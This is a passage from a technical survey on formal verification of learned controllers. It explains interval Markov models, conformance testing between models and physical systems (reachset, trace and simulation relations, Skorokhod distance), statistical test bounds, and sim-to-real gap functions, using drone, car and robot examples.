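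Large PRISM models usually consist of several modules, such as one for the drone and one for the wind. When two modules with intervals take a step together, PRISM multiplies their intervals and uses the products as bounds on the combined transitions. This can add pessimism of the kind described above. Suppose each of two modules takes its first branch with a probability between 0.4 and 0.6, and its second branch otherwise. The chance that both take the same branch is at most 0.52. But each of the four combined transitions gets an interval from 0.16 to 0.36, and those intervals allow a chance as high as 0.68. Someone who gets a disappointing bound should therefore check whether it comes from the data or from how the model is divided.

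The other widely used tool is Storm (2026). Version 1.9.0 (August 2024) added interval models and robust value iteration, and version 1.12.0 (March 2026) added support for verifying interval Markov chains. Version 1.13.0 (May 2026) added support for exact intervals in Storm's Python interface and bounded model checking for interval models, which suits claims about a fixed number of steps. Storm is also the better choice for shared parameters, since Heck and colleagues built their version of parameter lifting on it.

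The solvers are also subject to the rounding errors described earlier. Bahmani and colleagues found that when two successors have almost equal values, rounding can make nature switch back and forth between them, so a program that stops only when the values stop changing may never finish. Their implementation stops as soon as the total no longer falls. If such a program computes a worst case of 0.0099999, that is weak evidence that the system meets a limit of 0.01, unless someone has also bounded the numerical error.

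## Testing whether the model contains the system's behaviour

A worst-case bound covers the deployed drone only if the drone is one of the systems the intervals allow. Yes-or-no guarantees depend on a similar condition that ignores probabilities, which is that the model can do everything the system can do. If this holds and nothing the model can do is unsafe, then the system is safe too, with no loss of margin. The gust that causes a direct crash breaks this condition, however rare it is.

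If the model contains all of the system's behaviours, a claim proved for every behaviour of the model, such as "the drone never hits a wall", also holds for the system. Claims that some behaviour is possible don't transfer this way, because the real drone might be unable to reach its charging pad even if the modelled drone can. Containment alone also doesn't make a model useful, since a model that allows everything contains every system but can't be used to prove anything about them.

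When both sides are formal models, people can prove containment. Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, did this for a car on a highway. They first proved that the car never hits the one ahead if its controller chooses only accelerations that pass a safety check. They then wrote a second model, whose controller uses the three outputs of a neural network to decide whether the car brakes, holds its speed or accelerates, and applies the same check. KeYmaera X took about seven seconds to prove that every transition of the second model is also a transition of the first, if one ignores the three outputs, which the first model lacks. The safety theorem therefore holds for the second model too.

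This model did not contain the behaviour of the simulator in which the networks drove. In the written specification, braking always slows a moving car. In the simulator's default setting, the brake action lowers a target speed, and a separate controller moves the car towards that target. A car travelling at 10 with a target of 20 therefore speeds up to 15 when the network selects the brake action. Prebet and colleagues changed the setting and trained a new network, but some simulated cars still crashed while braking as the proof requires. The simulator moved the cars in coarse time steps, and these crashes disappeared with finer steps. The simulator's physics was wrong here, so a failed comparison doesn't by itself show whether to correct the model or the simulator.

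Nobody can list all the transitions of a physical car, so for real machines engineers have to test containment.

### Three conformance relations

A conformance relation specifies what the model must contain. *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees* (Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff, 2026) defines three, listed below from weakest to strongest. In each, a test case consists of a starting state and a sequence of inputs, such as motor commands. The same test case can produce many different output sequences, called traces, because of disturbances and sensor noise.

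| Relation | What the model must contain | What carries over |
|---|---|---|
| Reachset conformance | Every output possible at each time | Claims that the output is never unsafe |
| Trace conformance | Every whole trace | Claims about the order of outputs as well |
| Simulation conformance | Every step, starting from the same internal state | Claims about internal states as well |

In symbols, reachset conformance requires

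Yₖ(system) ⊆ Yₖ(model)

for every time k and every test case, where Yₖ is the set of outputs possible at time k.

Suppose a gust pushes a hovering drone one metre to the left (−1) or to the right (+1). In the model, the drone swings to the opposite side by the next step, but the real drone stays where the gust left it. At both steps, the possible positions are −1 and 1 for both the model and the real drone, so the model is reachset-conformant. Yet the claim "the drone is never on the right twice in a row" is true of the model and false of the real drone. The model is not trace-conformant, because the real drone can produce the trace (1, 1) and the model can't.

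Trace conformance covers only the outputs. If the output is the drone's position, a trace-conformant model could produce all the right positions with the wrong battery temperatures, so a proof that the battery never overheats wouldn't carry over. Simulation conformance covers the internal state as well. (The name comes from theoretical computer science and doesn't refer to computer simulations.) Testing it requires measuring the full internal state, but engineers can then check one step at a time. They start the model in one measured state and check whether it can reach the next measured state and output. If every step of a run passes, the model can reproduce the whole run, since it can always continue from the state it has just reached.

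### When the policy reacts to the outputs

The definition of reachset conformance uses inputs that someone fixes in advance, but a learned policy chooses its inputs in response to what it observes. This difference can make a proof worthless. Let y₁ be the hovering drone's position after the gust, either −1 or 1, and let u be a command that shifts it before the next step:

model: y₂ = −y₁ + u

system: y₂ = y₁ + u

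For any input u fixed in advance, the model and the system can both reach u − 1 and u + 1 and nothing else. Engineers who compare only reachable sets will therefore never see a difference, however many preplanned flights they make.

Now let the policy be u = y₁. Then y₂ is always 0 in the model, but 2 or −2 in the system. If there is a wall 1.5 metres away on each side, the drone provably never touches a wall in the model, but the real drone hits one on every flight.

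Trace conformance rules this out. With u = 0, the model can produce only the traces (1, −1) and (−1, 1), while the drone produces (1, 1) or (−1, −1), so a single flight with u = 0 shows that the model isn't trace-conformant.

More generally, a trace-conformant model stays conformant when a policy chooses the inputs based on earlier outputs. Suppose the real system runs under a policy and produces a certain sequence of inputs and outputs. The system could have produced the same outputs if those inputs had been fixed in advance, so by trace conformance the model can produce them too. Given the same outputs, the policy can choose the same inputs again, so the model can produce the same run under the policy.

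This argument holds only if the relation covers every input sequence the policy might choose and the outputs include everything the policy reads. It fails, for example, if the policy reads the battery temperature but the engineers compared only positions.

Engineers can also catch the error by testing the closed loop, with the policy running in both the model and the system. The model then predicts 0, but the first flight gives 2 or −2. If the closed-loop model passes, reachset conformance is enough to carry over a safety proof, but only for the policy they tested. A policy that always chooses u = 0 would pass in this example. If further training then changed it to u = y₁, the earlier flights would provide no evidence about the new danger.

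### Enlarging a model until it covers the data

A deterministic model predicts one trace per test case, so almost any measurement refutes it. Conformant identification repairs such a model by adding just enough uncertainty. Lützow and Althoff (2024), in *Reachset-Conformant System Identification*, set out the basic method:

1. Choose a nominal model, from physics or by fitting one to data.
2. Decide where uncertainty enters, for example through the starting state, the wind or the sensors, and give each source an adjustable width.
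3. For every recorded run, require that disturbances within these widths can account for the measurements.
4. Among all widths that satisfy this, choose the ones that make the reachable sets smallest.

With linear models, steps 3 and 4 form a linear program. For nonlinear models, the method uses a linear approximation around each test case.

Suppose that in a model, a drone moves one metre forward per step, and wind shifts it forward or back by at most a distance a at each step. On a recorded flight, the drone is 0.2 metres ahead of the windless prediction after one step and 0.1 metres behind it after two. Reachset conformance allows different gusts to explain each measurement. A gust of 0.2 explains the first, and two gusts that add up to −0.1 explain the second, so a = 0.2 is enough. Trace conformance requires one series of gusts to explain both measurements. The gusts must then be 0.2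 and −0.3, so a must be at least 0.3.

Lützow and Althoff tested the reachset version on four simulated systems. For each system they generated 100 datasets of 20 test cases and ran every test case ten times. When the method was given the dynamics and the places where disturbances entered, its reachable sets were on average as small as those computed from the true uncertainty. When it could add only sensor error, the sets were 1.88 times as large, and some still failed to contain later runs. Lützow and Althoff also learned the dynamics of two of the systems from scratch, using more data, and the resulting sets were 6.5 times as large on average. A conformant model can therefore cover every measurement and still be too loose to prove safety.

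Because of the linear approximation, a computed set can contain a measurement that the nonlinear model can't reach. Lützow and Althoff therefore require that the later safety analysis use a reachability algorithm at least as pessimistic as the one used for identification. ConfID, the method in the 2026 paper by Lützow and colleagues, instead adds the approximation error to the model's uncertainty. They tested it on a simulated four-rotor drone that was 5% heavier than its model. Without the correction, simulation-conformant models reproduced only about 70% of runs when disturbances were large. With it, they reproduced all the runs used to build them and about 96% of new ones, but the sets grew by between 7% and 30%.

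ConfID can build a model for any of the three relations, so their drawbacks can be compared. The table shows results from 50 repetitions of the quadrotor experiment, each using 200 runs to build each model and 100 new runs to test it.

| Relation used to build the model | New runs reproduced as whole traces | New runs reproduced step by step | Relative size of reachable sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reachset | 0% | 0% | 1.00 |
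| Trace | 97% | 0% | 1.01 |
| Simulation | 100% | 98% | 1.67 |

The percentages are lower bounds, because the search for a matching run can miss one. Requiring whole traces made the sets only 1% larger and cut the computation from about seven seconds to one, because the program needs one explanation per run instead of one per time step. If these results are typical, there is little reason to use the weaker relation for a system with a feedback policy. Simulation conformance takes more work and is worthwhile mainly when the safety claim concerns internal states.

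If engineers cannot enlarge the model to cover the data without breaking the proof, they can use relations that allow a bounded error, which the next section describes.

### What a finite number of tests can show

One run outside the model's behaviour refutes conformance, provided that the measurement is correct and the run followed the recorded test case. Refuting trace conformance also requires showing that no allowed disturbance could have produced the run in the model. The linear program determines this for a linear model, but a search with a nonlinear model may miss such a disturbance even if one exists.

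Lützow and Althoff state that engineers can check conformance for the samples they have but can't prove it in general. The next run could always show behaviour that the model doesn't contain. However, engineers can bound how often this happens if new runs come from the same distribution as the recorded ones.

The bound depends on n, the number of recorded runs, and d, the number of adjustable widths. Imagine n + 1 runs from which the engineers set one aside at random and build the model from the rest. The run they set aside can escape the model only if including it would have changed the widths. At most d of the n + 1 runs can have this effect, assuming that the linear program has a unique solution and some technical conditions hold. The average chance that a new run escapes is therefore at most

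d / (n + 1).

This is an average over datasets, and an unlucky dataset could give a worse model. Lützow and colleagues therefore give a second bound. The chance of getting a dataset whose model misses more than a fraction ε of new runs is at most

Σᵢ₌₀ᵈ⁻¹ C(n, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)ⁿ⁻ⁱ.

For a pendulum model with five widths, 500 runs are enough to show with more than 99.9999% confidence that at least 95% of new runs conform. Showing that at least 98% conform takes about 1,160 runs. The researchers checked the second bound at 99% confidence on 2,400 simulated datasets. Five of them fell short, within the 24 that the bound allows.

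A safety proof about such a model becomes a probabilistic claim about the system. If no behaviour of the model is unsafe, a new run can be unsafe only when the model does not contain it, so the probability of an unsafe run is at most ε. For ε = 0.01 with 95% confidence, engineers need 299 runs if the model has one width, 913 if it has five, and about 2,300 if it has 16, as the quadrotor model did.

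The first of these numbers matches the 299 safe missions that supported the same claim without any model, so conformance testing doesn't reduce the number of flights. Its advantage is that the flights don't have to be dangerous. Engineers can fly the drone in an open field, build a conformant model, and use the model to check whether the drone would stay clear of walls. This works only if the wind and the commands near walls resemble those in the field.

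To support a claim about whole missions, the recorded runs also have to be as long as missions. The pendulum runs lasted ten steps of 0.05 seconds, or half a second. A ten-minute flight contains 1,200 half-second intervals, and the system could behave in a way the model doesn't cover in any of them. Even if the model covers 99% of half-second runs, that bound is not useful for the whole flight.

Lützow and colleagues also used measurements from an industrial robot, and their models again covered about 98% of new test cases. But each test case was a half-second window from one of 34 recorded movements, so the result is much stronger evidence about other windows from those recordings than about movements that nobody recorded. The result also applies to the signals after filtering, which may have removed brief jolts.

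A result such as "99% of runs conform" may not hold for a new policy, because the new policy could more often choose the inputs on which the model fails. The intervals computed from an old policy's flights have the same limitation.

Engineers also have to choose between hard tests and typical ones. Hard tests are more likely to refute a bad model, but the resulting percentage doesn't describe normal operation. Typical tests give a percentage that does, but they may miss rare failures. Prebet and colleagues ran one of their networks from 1,000 random starting positions behind a car that braked hard, and saw no crashes. A verification tool then searched for inputs on which the network chose an unsafe action, and simulations based on these inputs produced 8,713 crashes. The results are compatible because 1,000 safe runs show only that fewer than about 0.3% of starts drawn in the same way lead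 to a crash.

A guarantee without such a percentage requires an assumption that the tests can't establish, such as a known limit on the wind or a Lipschitz constant. Checks during operation can reveal some violations of these assumptions.

### Models built from separately tested parts

Few companies can test a complete car hundreds of times for every change to its brakes. *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Lützow, Urbano and colleagues, 2026) studies how to reuse tests after a change and combine tests of separate parts.

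The data come from eight stops on a brake test bench, all from 100 km/h with the same commanded pressure. The temperature varied, and the brake surface was dry, wet or corroded. A single deterministic model fitted the stops poorly, with a mean squared error in pressure of 0.175, compared with at most 0.023 for models fitted to each stop separately. A reachset-conformant model built from six of the stops covered all eight.

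However, the two new stops are weak evidence. With six widths and six runs, the formula d/(n + 1) allows an average escape rate of up to 6/7, so it guarantees only that the model covers at least 14% of new stops on average. The paper acknowledges that a useful guarantee would require considerably more tests, with varied commands.

The researchers then doubled a gain in the software that controls the brake pressure. On the next stop, the pressure left the predicted range 0.2 to 0.4 seconds after the start, so this one run refuted the old model for the new software. They enlarged the uncertainty sets until the model covered the run. Since they chose the sets to fit this run, the run provides almost no evidence that the updated model will cover the next one.

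The paper's main theorem is that reachset conformance still holds when engineers connect components in series, in parallel or in a feedback loop. A manufacturer could then test a pump and a brake disc separately, before the complete car exists. For three components with ten versions each, it would analyse 30 individual versions instead of 1,000 combinations.

The part about feedback seems to contradict the drone example, in which a reachset-conformant model became wrong as soon as the policy closed the loop. The theorem avoids this error because its proof passes whole sets around the loop, combining every command with every position. The positions −1 and 1 lead to the commands −1 and 1, so the possible values of y₂ are −2, 0 and 2, which include the real drone's −2 and 2. A more precise tool would track that the command 1 occurs only with the position 1. It would compute that y₂ is always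 0, which is true of the model but not of the drone.

Anyone who relies on the theorem must therefore use the cruder calculation. The same problem can arise when components are connected in series, if the second component's output depends on earlier inputs. It doesn't affect the brake model, because the braking torque depends only on the current pressure.

The cruder calculation also fails to show the benefit of feedback. With the policy u = −y₁, the real drone always returns to 0, but passing sets around the loop again gives −2, 0 and 2. A proof that a controller corrects errors usually depends on matching each command to the observation that led to it, and trace conformance makes that matching valid.

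Statistical guarantees for separate components can be combined. A run can escape the combined model only if it escapes the model of at least one component, so the probability of escape is at most the sum of the components' escape probabilities. This requires testing each component under conditions that resemble those inside the complete system. For the brakes, Lützow and colleagues combined a neural network model of the hydraulic unit, which has 18 widths, with a friction model that has three. With 21 widths and eight runs, the bound guarantees nothing. Lowering the bound on the average escape rate to 1% would take 2,099 runs of each component.

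## Carrying a proof over when the system only stays close to the model

A deterministic model does not satisfy the containment relations of the previous section, because no real drone exactly follows the single path the model predicts. A proof about the model can still carry over to the drone if the drone stays close to that path and the proof leaves a safety margin that covers the deviation.

Suppose the proof shows that the modelled drone always stays at least 0.8 metres from a wall. Suppose also that the real drone, given the same start and commands, is never more than 0.5 metres from where the model puts it. Then the real drone always stays at least 0.3 metres from the wall. If it ever came within 0.2 metres, the modelled drone would be within 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7 metres of the wall at the same moment, which the proof rules out.

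The 0.8 metres is the robustness margin. In general, if the model meets a property with a margin above δ, and the system always stays within δ of the model, the system meets the property too. A proof that shows only that the drone never touches the wall doesn't establish a margin. Engineers can often get one by repeating the proof with the wall moved 0.5 metres closer.

The rule also works for longer requirements, such as "always stay clear of the wall and eventually reach the pad". The margin of an "always" statement is the smallest margin at any time, the margin of an "eventually" statement is the largest, and the margin of an "and" statement is the smaller of its two parts' margins. If every number in a list changes by at most δ, its smallest and largest values also change by at most δ, so the margin of the whole requirement falls by at most δ.

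This assumes that the margin and the deviation are in the same units. If a car must keep at least its stopping distance from an obstacle, the margin is in metres, but a deviation in speed is in metres per second. A car that brakes at 6 metres per second squared needs 75 metres to stop from 30 metres per second and 80 metres from 31, so a deviation of 1 metre per second uses up five metres of margin.

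### When the system runs early or late

Comparing predicted and actual positions at the same instant can make a good model seem inaccurate. A drone that exactly follows its predicted path at 10 metres per second, but a tenth of a second late, is always a metre from its predicted position.

Abbas, Hoxha and colleagues (2014), in *Conformance Testing as Falsification for Cyber-Physical Systems*, therefore allow an error in time as well as in value. Two traces y and y′ are (τ, ε)-close if for every time t there is a time s with

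|t − s| < τ and |y(t) − y′(s)| < ε,

and the same holds with the traces swapped. If the system switches between modes, such as gears, the two points must also come after the same number of switches. Two systems are (τ, ε)-conformant if this holds for every start and input over the length of the test.

This definition doesn't constrain the order of events within the time window. Suppose a controller should send a short "unlock" pulse and then a short "release" pulse 0.1 seconds later. An implementation that sends them in the wrong order still passes with τ = 0.2 seconds, because each pulse has a match within that time.

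The Skorokhod metric closes this gap. Deshmukh, Majumdar and Prabhu (2015), in *Quantifying Conformance using the Skorokhod Metric*, apply it to conformance testing. It lets one trace's clock speed up and slow down, but never run backwards. If r(t) is the adjusted clock, the distance between traces x and y is the smallest value, over all such clocks, of

max( largest |r(t) − t|, largest |x(r(t)) − y(t)| ).

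Two traces are close if the largest time shift between them and the largest error in value that remains after the times are aligned are both small. Deshmukh and colleagues prove that if one trace meets a requirement, any trace close to it meets the same requirement with looser thresholds and time limits. The order of events stays the same.

How much a time shift matters depends on the claim. In the table, the shift is assumed to be at most 0.2 seconds and the remaining error at most 0.5 metres.

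| Proved for the model | Carries over to the system |
|---|---|
| Never within 0.8 m of a wall | Never within 0.3 m of it |
| Reaches the pad within 60 s of the start | Comes within 0.5 m of the pad within 60.2 s |
| Begins to climb within 2 s of an alarm | Begins to climb within 2.4 s |
| Never within 3 m of another drone that crosses at 10 m/s | Never within 0.5 m of it |

The time shift doesn't affect the first claim, because the wall doesn't move. It loosens the deadline by 0.2 seconds. It loosens the alarm claim by 0.4 seconds, because the alarm can come 0.2 seconds early and the climb 0.2 seconds late. In the last row, the other drone can move two metres during the shift, so a "never enter this area" claim is unaffected by timing only if the area stays still.

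Recorded traces also have gaps between samples. A drone flying at 10 metres per second and logging its position every tenth of a second can be half a metre from the nearest logged point, which is more than the 0.3 metres of clearance left. To account for this, Deshmukh and colleagues add twice the largest possible error between samples to the measured distance.

### Searching for the input with the largest deviation

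The rule needs a deviation that holds for every input, but engineers can run only some of them. Both groups use a search to look for bad ones:

1. Describe each input by a few numbers, such as the throttle position at ten moments.
2. Run both systems on the same input and compute the distance between their outputs.
3. Use the result to choose a new input that is likely to give a larger distance.
4. Stop when the distance exceeds the allowed limit or the budget runs out.

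If a search finds an input where the deviation exceeds the limit, the systems are further apart than allowed, but a search that finds no such input proves very little. Suppose the deviation is 0.1 metres on almost every input but two metres on one input in a thousand. Then 300 random runs have a 74% chance of missing the large deviation. A guided search usually does better, but it can get stuck at a local maximum, and it covers only inputs that can be described by the few parameters it varies.

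In one experiment, Abbas and colleagues made 15 altered versions of a simulated navigation system with 16 modes. Whenever a version's mode differed from the original's, the two had to match again within half a second. The researchers ran 20 searches for violations on each version, with up to 500 tests per search. They found violations in 12 versions, but for one of these, seven of the 20 searches found nothing. No search found a violation in the other three, and the researchers concluded that these conform. That seems likely after 10,000 tests each, but the tests don't prove it.

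They also looked for the smallest ε that two systems satisfy. For two versions of a car's fuel controller, one using lookup tables and the other polynomials, it lay between 0.7175 and 0.7183 with τ = 0.01 seconds. For a simple transmission model and a detailed commercial engine model, it lay between 4.8833 and 4.8834 with τ = 0.0005 seconds. The lower end of each range is reliable because the search found inputs for which ε must be larger. The upper end is less certain because it rests only on the search finding no worse input.

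The second result also combines engine speed in revolutions per minute with road speed in miles per hour. An error of 4.88 would be negligible in the first and noticeable in the second. Deshmukh and colleagues avoid this problem by scaling time and each output so that one unit of each is equally undesirable. In their study of an aircraft's pitch controller, one unit is either half a second or 0.08 radians, and the most they would tolerate is one unit. They compared a controller that acts continuously with a digital version that updates at intervals, using about 100 simulations per interval:

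| Time between updates | Largest distance found |
|---|---|
| 0.01 s | 0.012 |
| 0.05 s | 0.049 |
| 0.1 s | 0.11 |
| 0.3 s | 0.39 |
| 0.5 s | 1.51 |

A controller that updates every 0.3 seconds seems acceptable, and one that updates every half second is not.

In a second study, they compared a complex engine model with a polynomial approximation that verification tools can handle. The largest distances they found at three engine speeds were between 0.20 and 0.31, where one unit is half a second or 10% of the target air-to-fuel ratio. In a third study, the two engine controllers differed only in their method of numerical integration, which few people would list among the premises of a proof. After 296 simulations, the search found an input that put them 1.04 apart, just over the limit of 1.0.

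All of these studies compare one simulation with another. The same search works on a physical machine, but each test requires running the machine, and some of the inputs the search tries may be dangerous.

### Replacing one part of a feedback loop

Engineers may know how far a new sensor's readings deviate from the old one's without having tested the whole aircraft with it. Feedback can enlarge this deviation. Suppose the new sensor's reading is off by up to 0.1 metres, and the controller responds to any error by moving the aircraft half that distance, which the sensor then picks up. The total deviation is at most 0.1 + 0.05 + 0.025 + … = 0.2 metres. If the controller moved the aircraft by the full error or more each time, the sum would have no limit.

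*Towards composition of conformant systems* (Abbas and Fainekos, 2015) proves a small-gain theorem for (τ, ε)-conformance, which gives conditions under which a loop with a replaced part stays close to the original loop. If engineers can't verify such conditions, they have to measure the deviation with the policy running in the complete loop.

### Systems that behave randomly

In gusty wind, a drone may stay within half a metre of its model on most flights and drift further on a few. Qin, Hashemi and colleagues (2023), in *Conformance Testing for Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems*, extend the margin argument to this case. Suppose the deviation is at most ε with probability 0.97, and the model keeps a margin above ε with probability 0.99. A flight can be unsafe only if the deviation exceeds ε or the model's margin doesn't. The first has probability at most 0.03 and the second at most 0.01.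 Adding them, as for the errors of several intervals, shows that the flight is safe with probability at least

1 − (0.03 + 0.01) = 0.96.

This step, called the union bound, requires both probabilities to refer to the same mix of inputs, and each measured deviation to come from running the model and the system on the same input. If engineers measure deviations in calm air but compute the model's margin for all weather, they can't add the two probabilities.

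The claim is that the drone crashes on at most one in 100 missions. That 1% must cover both the missions where the model loses its margin and those where the deviation exceeds ε. If the model keeps its margin on 99.5% of missions, the deviation may exceed ε on only 0.5%.

To estimate ε, Qin and colleagues use conformal prediction, a statistical method that assumes nothing about the shape of the distribution. With 99 paired runs, they would sort the deviations and take the 97th smallest as ε. A new run is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so its deviation is at most ε with probability 0.97. This probability is an average over possible sets of 99 runs, and about 6% of those sets would give an ε that covers fewer than 94% of new runs.

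Randomness that engineers can't reproduce makes the deviation look larger. In an example from Qin and colleagues, two identical systems each produce a random output spread evenly over a range. If the range is one metre wide and the outputs are independent, they are within half a metre of each other only 75% of the time. The safety bound is still valid, but too pessimistic. Engineers can avoid this in a simulator by giving both systems the same random gusts.

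The researchers tested the method on four simulated problems, each with two controllers for the same machine. On new runs, the deviation stayed below the estimated ε about as often as intended or slightly more. The transferred margins were much less useful. In the simplest problem, a vehicle must follow a moving series of target areas. The first controller had a margin of at least 0.30 on 95% of runs, and the deviation was at most 0.71 on 95%. This guarantees the second controller a margin of only −0.41, which doesn't show that it is safe, although its measured margin was 0.11.

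In a lane-keeping test, the car had to stay within 2.25 of the lane's centre, and ε was 1.88. For any safety margin to carry over, the first controller had to keep the car within 0.37 (2.25 − 1.88) of the centre, but most runs started further out than that.

A similar calculation works for the average margin over the worst 1% of runs:

| Problem | First controller's margin | Deviation | Guaranteed for the second | Measured for the second |
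|---|---|---|---|---|
| F-16 fighter avoiding the ground | 62.3 | 200.3 | −138.0 | 62.3 |
| Spacecraft meeting another | 0.00 | 0.19 | −0.19 | −0.08 |

The changed F-16 controller lost no margin. The calculation subtracts the flight's largest deviation from its smallest margin, even if the aircraft was high above the ground when it deviated most. For the spacecraft, some pessimism was justified because the second controller broke the requirement in its worst runs.

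This subtraction does not generally work for quantiles, such as the margin exceeded on 95% of runs, although Qin and colleagues state that it does. If two independent faults each affect 4% of runs, neither shows up at the 95% level, yet 7.8% of runs have at least one. Quantiles need the union bound, which adds the failure probabilities.

Another guarantee covers all inputs at once, for cases where an attacker or an unusual user might choose the input. The method divides the possible inputs into a grid, estimates ε at each grid point and takes the largest. But the published proof doesn't divide the allowed error among the grid points, so the guarantee can fail more often than stated. The guarantee for a known mix of inputs doesn't have this problem.

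A weaker kind of conformance ignores individual runs. *Probabilistic Conformance for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Wang, Zarei and colleagues, 2021) requires only that two systems meet each requirement in a chosen set with nearly equal probability. A drone that crashes on 1% of flights, always in wind, would conform to one that crashes on 1% of flights, always in fog. This is enough to carry over a safety claim if the claim is one of the requirements compared. If the model crashes on 0.5% of missions and the two probabilities differ by at most 0.5 percentage points, the system meets the limit of 1%. But the comparison gives no information about other requirements.

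In experiments, a simplified Toyota powertrain model did not conform to the full model in its startup time, and a simplified power grid model did not conform in its largest voltage deviation. Neural networks for lane-keeping conformed to the slower controller they were meant to replace if they were large enough.

### Learning where the model is wrong

A single ε for the whole flight treats a deviation high above the ground like one just above it. A simulation-gap function instead bounds the model's error separately for each state and input. It covers one time step at a time:

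|f̂(x, u) − f(x, u)| ≤ γ(x, u),

where f is the model's prediction of the next state from state x and input u, f̂ is the next state in a detailed simulator, and γ is the gap function. There is one such bound for each state variable. Engineers can then replace the model's prediction with the range from f − γ to f + γ and design a controller that is safe for everything in that range. This enlarged model contains every step the simulator can take, so the proof needs no further margin.

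In *Quantification of Sim2Real Gap via Neural Simulation Gap Function*, Sangeerth and Jagtap (2025) learn γ with a neural network. They choose sample points so that every state and input is close to one of them, and run one step from each point in both the model and the simulator. Training penalises the network wherever its output is below the measured gap or above a ceiling. They then look for the lowest ceiling at which the network can still satisfy both conditions.

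The network's output bounds the true gap between the model and the system only at the sampled points. To extend the bound to other points, the method assumes a Lipschitz constant for the true gap and imposes one on the network. Adding the largest possible change between points to the network's output gives a bound for every state and input.

The added amount can be larger than the learned gap. For a small wheeled robot, the learned gap was at most 0.11 in one direction and 0.08 in the other. The published constants add about 0.20 to each, mostly because of the network's Lipschitz constant. The guaranteed bound on the gap can therefore reach 0.31, which is more than the 0.3 the robot can move in either direction per step. Denser samples or a smoother network would tighten the bound, but data collection and training already took a day and a half for a robot with two state variables. The Lipschitz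 constant of the true gap is also only estimated from data.

In the simulator, the controller designed without accounting for the gap hit an obstacle, while the one designed to account for it reached its target. In a simulated pendulum test, also, only the controller designed to account for the gap kept the angle within its limits.

This method assumes that the simulator always gives the same result for the same state and input. In *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026) tested a case where this assumption fails. They designed a controller for another wheeled robot using an earlier, deterministic gap function, then ran it 1,000 times from one starting point in a simulator with random noise. The robot collided with an obstacle in 44 runs. With a new gap function that accounts for noise, it never collided. By the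 rule of 3/n, zero collisions in 1,000 runs means that at most about 0.3% of runs from that starting point end in a collision, with 95% confidence.

The paper's formal guarantee is weaker than this result. The new function bounds the gap between the model's prediction and the simulator's average next state, which the researchers estimate from 1,000 repeats of each step. The average path can be safe even when every run crashes, for example if gusts push half the runs into a pillar on the left and half into one on the right, so that the average path goes between them.

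Sangeerth and colleagues report a guarantee of 95.95% for the robot and 93.8% for a pendulum. Their proof establishes the bound for one state and input at a time, not for all the states in a run, so these figures are not the probability of a safe run. For the robot, putting the published variances, tolerances and sample size into the paper's formula also gives about 57%, not 95.95%.

Both papers measure the gap between a simple model and a detailed simulator, and leave comparison with a physical robot to future work. Any gap between the simulator and the robot adds to the one they measure. If a proof guarantees a clearance of 0.8 metres in the model, and the simulator stays within 0.5 metres of the model, the proof rules out a collision only if the real drone deviates from the simulator by less than 0.3 metres. Evidence about that deviation has to come from flying the real drone.

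Those flights also have to measure the quantity that the safety limit applies to, because a small deviation in position, for example, does not show that force stays within its limit. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026), a survey of robotic manipulation, warns that a robot arm may place objects as accurately on real hardware as in simulation and still exceed its force limits.

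## Certifying a learned policy in an environment that is partly unknown

Once a neural policy is fixed, the drone and its surroundings form a single system whose behaviour engineers can measure. They can therefore certify the policy without understanding its weights, in four steps:

1. Freeze the policy.
2. Record the policy running in its environment, and use the data to bound how this closed loop behaves.
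3. Prove the safety claim for everything within the bounds.
4. Test the bounds on new data from the place where the policy will operate.

Freezing a policy means fixing its input scaling as well as its weights. *SMC-ES* (Curcio, Mancini and Tronci, 2026) rescales a network's inputs using a running average of sensor readings, updated during training. If such an average kept changing after the tests, the deployed policy would no longer be the one the engineers tested.

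Recent papers apply the procedure to policies that must work in many environments, policies transferred to a new environment, and policies trained in a simulator.

### A policy for many environments

Suppose a drone has to fly in all kinds of weather, and each day's weather is a separate environment. The drone's control policy passes in an environment if its crash probability there is at most 1%. Assume for now that engineers can find out exactly whether it passes. They draw 300 environments independently at random, and the policy passes in all of them. If it failed in more than 1% of environments, the chance of this result would be below 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 0.049. With 95% confidence, the policy fails in at most 1% of environments.

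Under this result, the crash probability is at most 1% on at least 99% of days, but it could be anything on the other days. The crash probability over all days could therefore be almost 2%. *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026), a survey, notes that leaving a share of cases uncovered can be undesirable in some safety-critical applications.

A smaller test would be the one from the section on data, which requires 299 safe missions in a row, with each mission on a different randomly chosen day. This test bounds only the crash probability averaged over all days. A policy that crashes on every mission on one day in 100 would still satisfy that bound. A company that flies 50 drones at once could lose all of them on such a day. Testing whole environments bounds how often such days occur.

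In practice, engineers see only a limited number of missions in each environment, so they don't know for certain whether the policy passes there. Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2024), in *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments*, account for this second layer of uncertainty as follows:

1. Sample environments and divide them into a training set and a verification set.
2. Train a policy on the training set and freeze it.
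3. Record runs in each verification environment and build an interval MDP from the counts.
4. Compute the policy's worst-case performance in each interval MDP.
5. Take the lowest of these values as the guaranteed level, and bound the share of all environments in which the policy falls below it.

The verification set has to be separate because a policy usually does better in the environments it trained on than in new ones.

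The last step has to allow for errors in the interval MDPs. In the experiments, each one had a 0.0001 chance of not containing its environment, and there were usually 300 of them. The chance that all 300 are right is then only 97%, which is too low for the 99% overall confidence that the researchers wanted. They therefore allow for a few wrong ones. The chance that two or more are wrong is about 0.0004. If at most one is wrong, the policy truly reaches the guaranteed level in at least 299 of the 300 environments. If it fell below this level in a share ε of all environments, the chance of drawing at most one of them would be

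(1 − ε)³⁰⁰ + 300ε(1 − ε)²⁹⁹.

Setting this equal to the remaining 0.0096 gives ε = 0.022. If the engineers knew each environment exactly, ε would be 0.015, so the second layer makes the bound only moderately worse. The paper reports a slightly more conservative bound of 0.027.

The bigger drawback is the amount of data needed in each environment. To show with 99.99% confidence that the crash probability on one day is at most 1%, engineers need 917 missions without a crash. Doing this for 300 days takes about 275,000 missions. The method therefore suits simulators and large fleets better than a single drone.

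The researchers tested it on six standard models, with up to a million simulated runs per environment. The table shows four of these models. The last column gives the share of 1,000 new environments in which the policy did worse than guaranteed.

| Model | States | Guaranteed level | True worst case in the sample | Below the guarantee |
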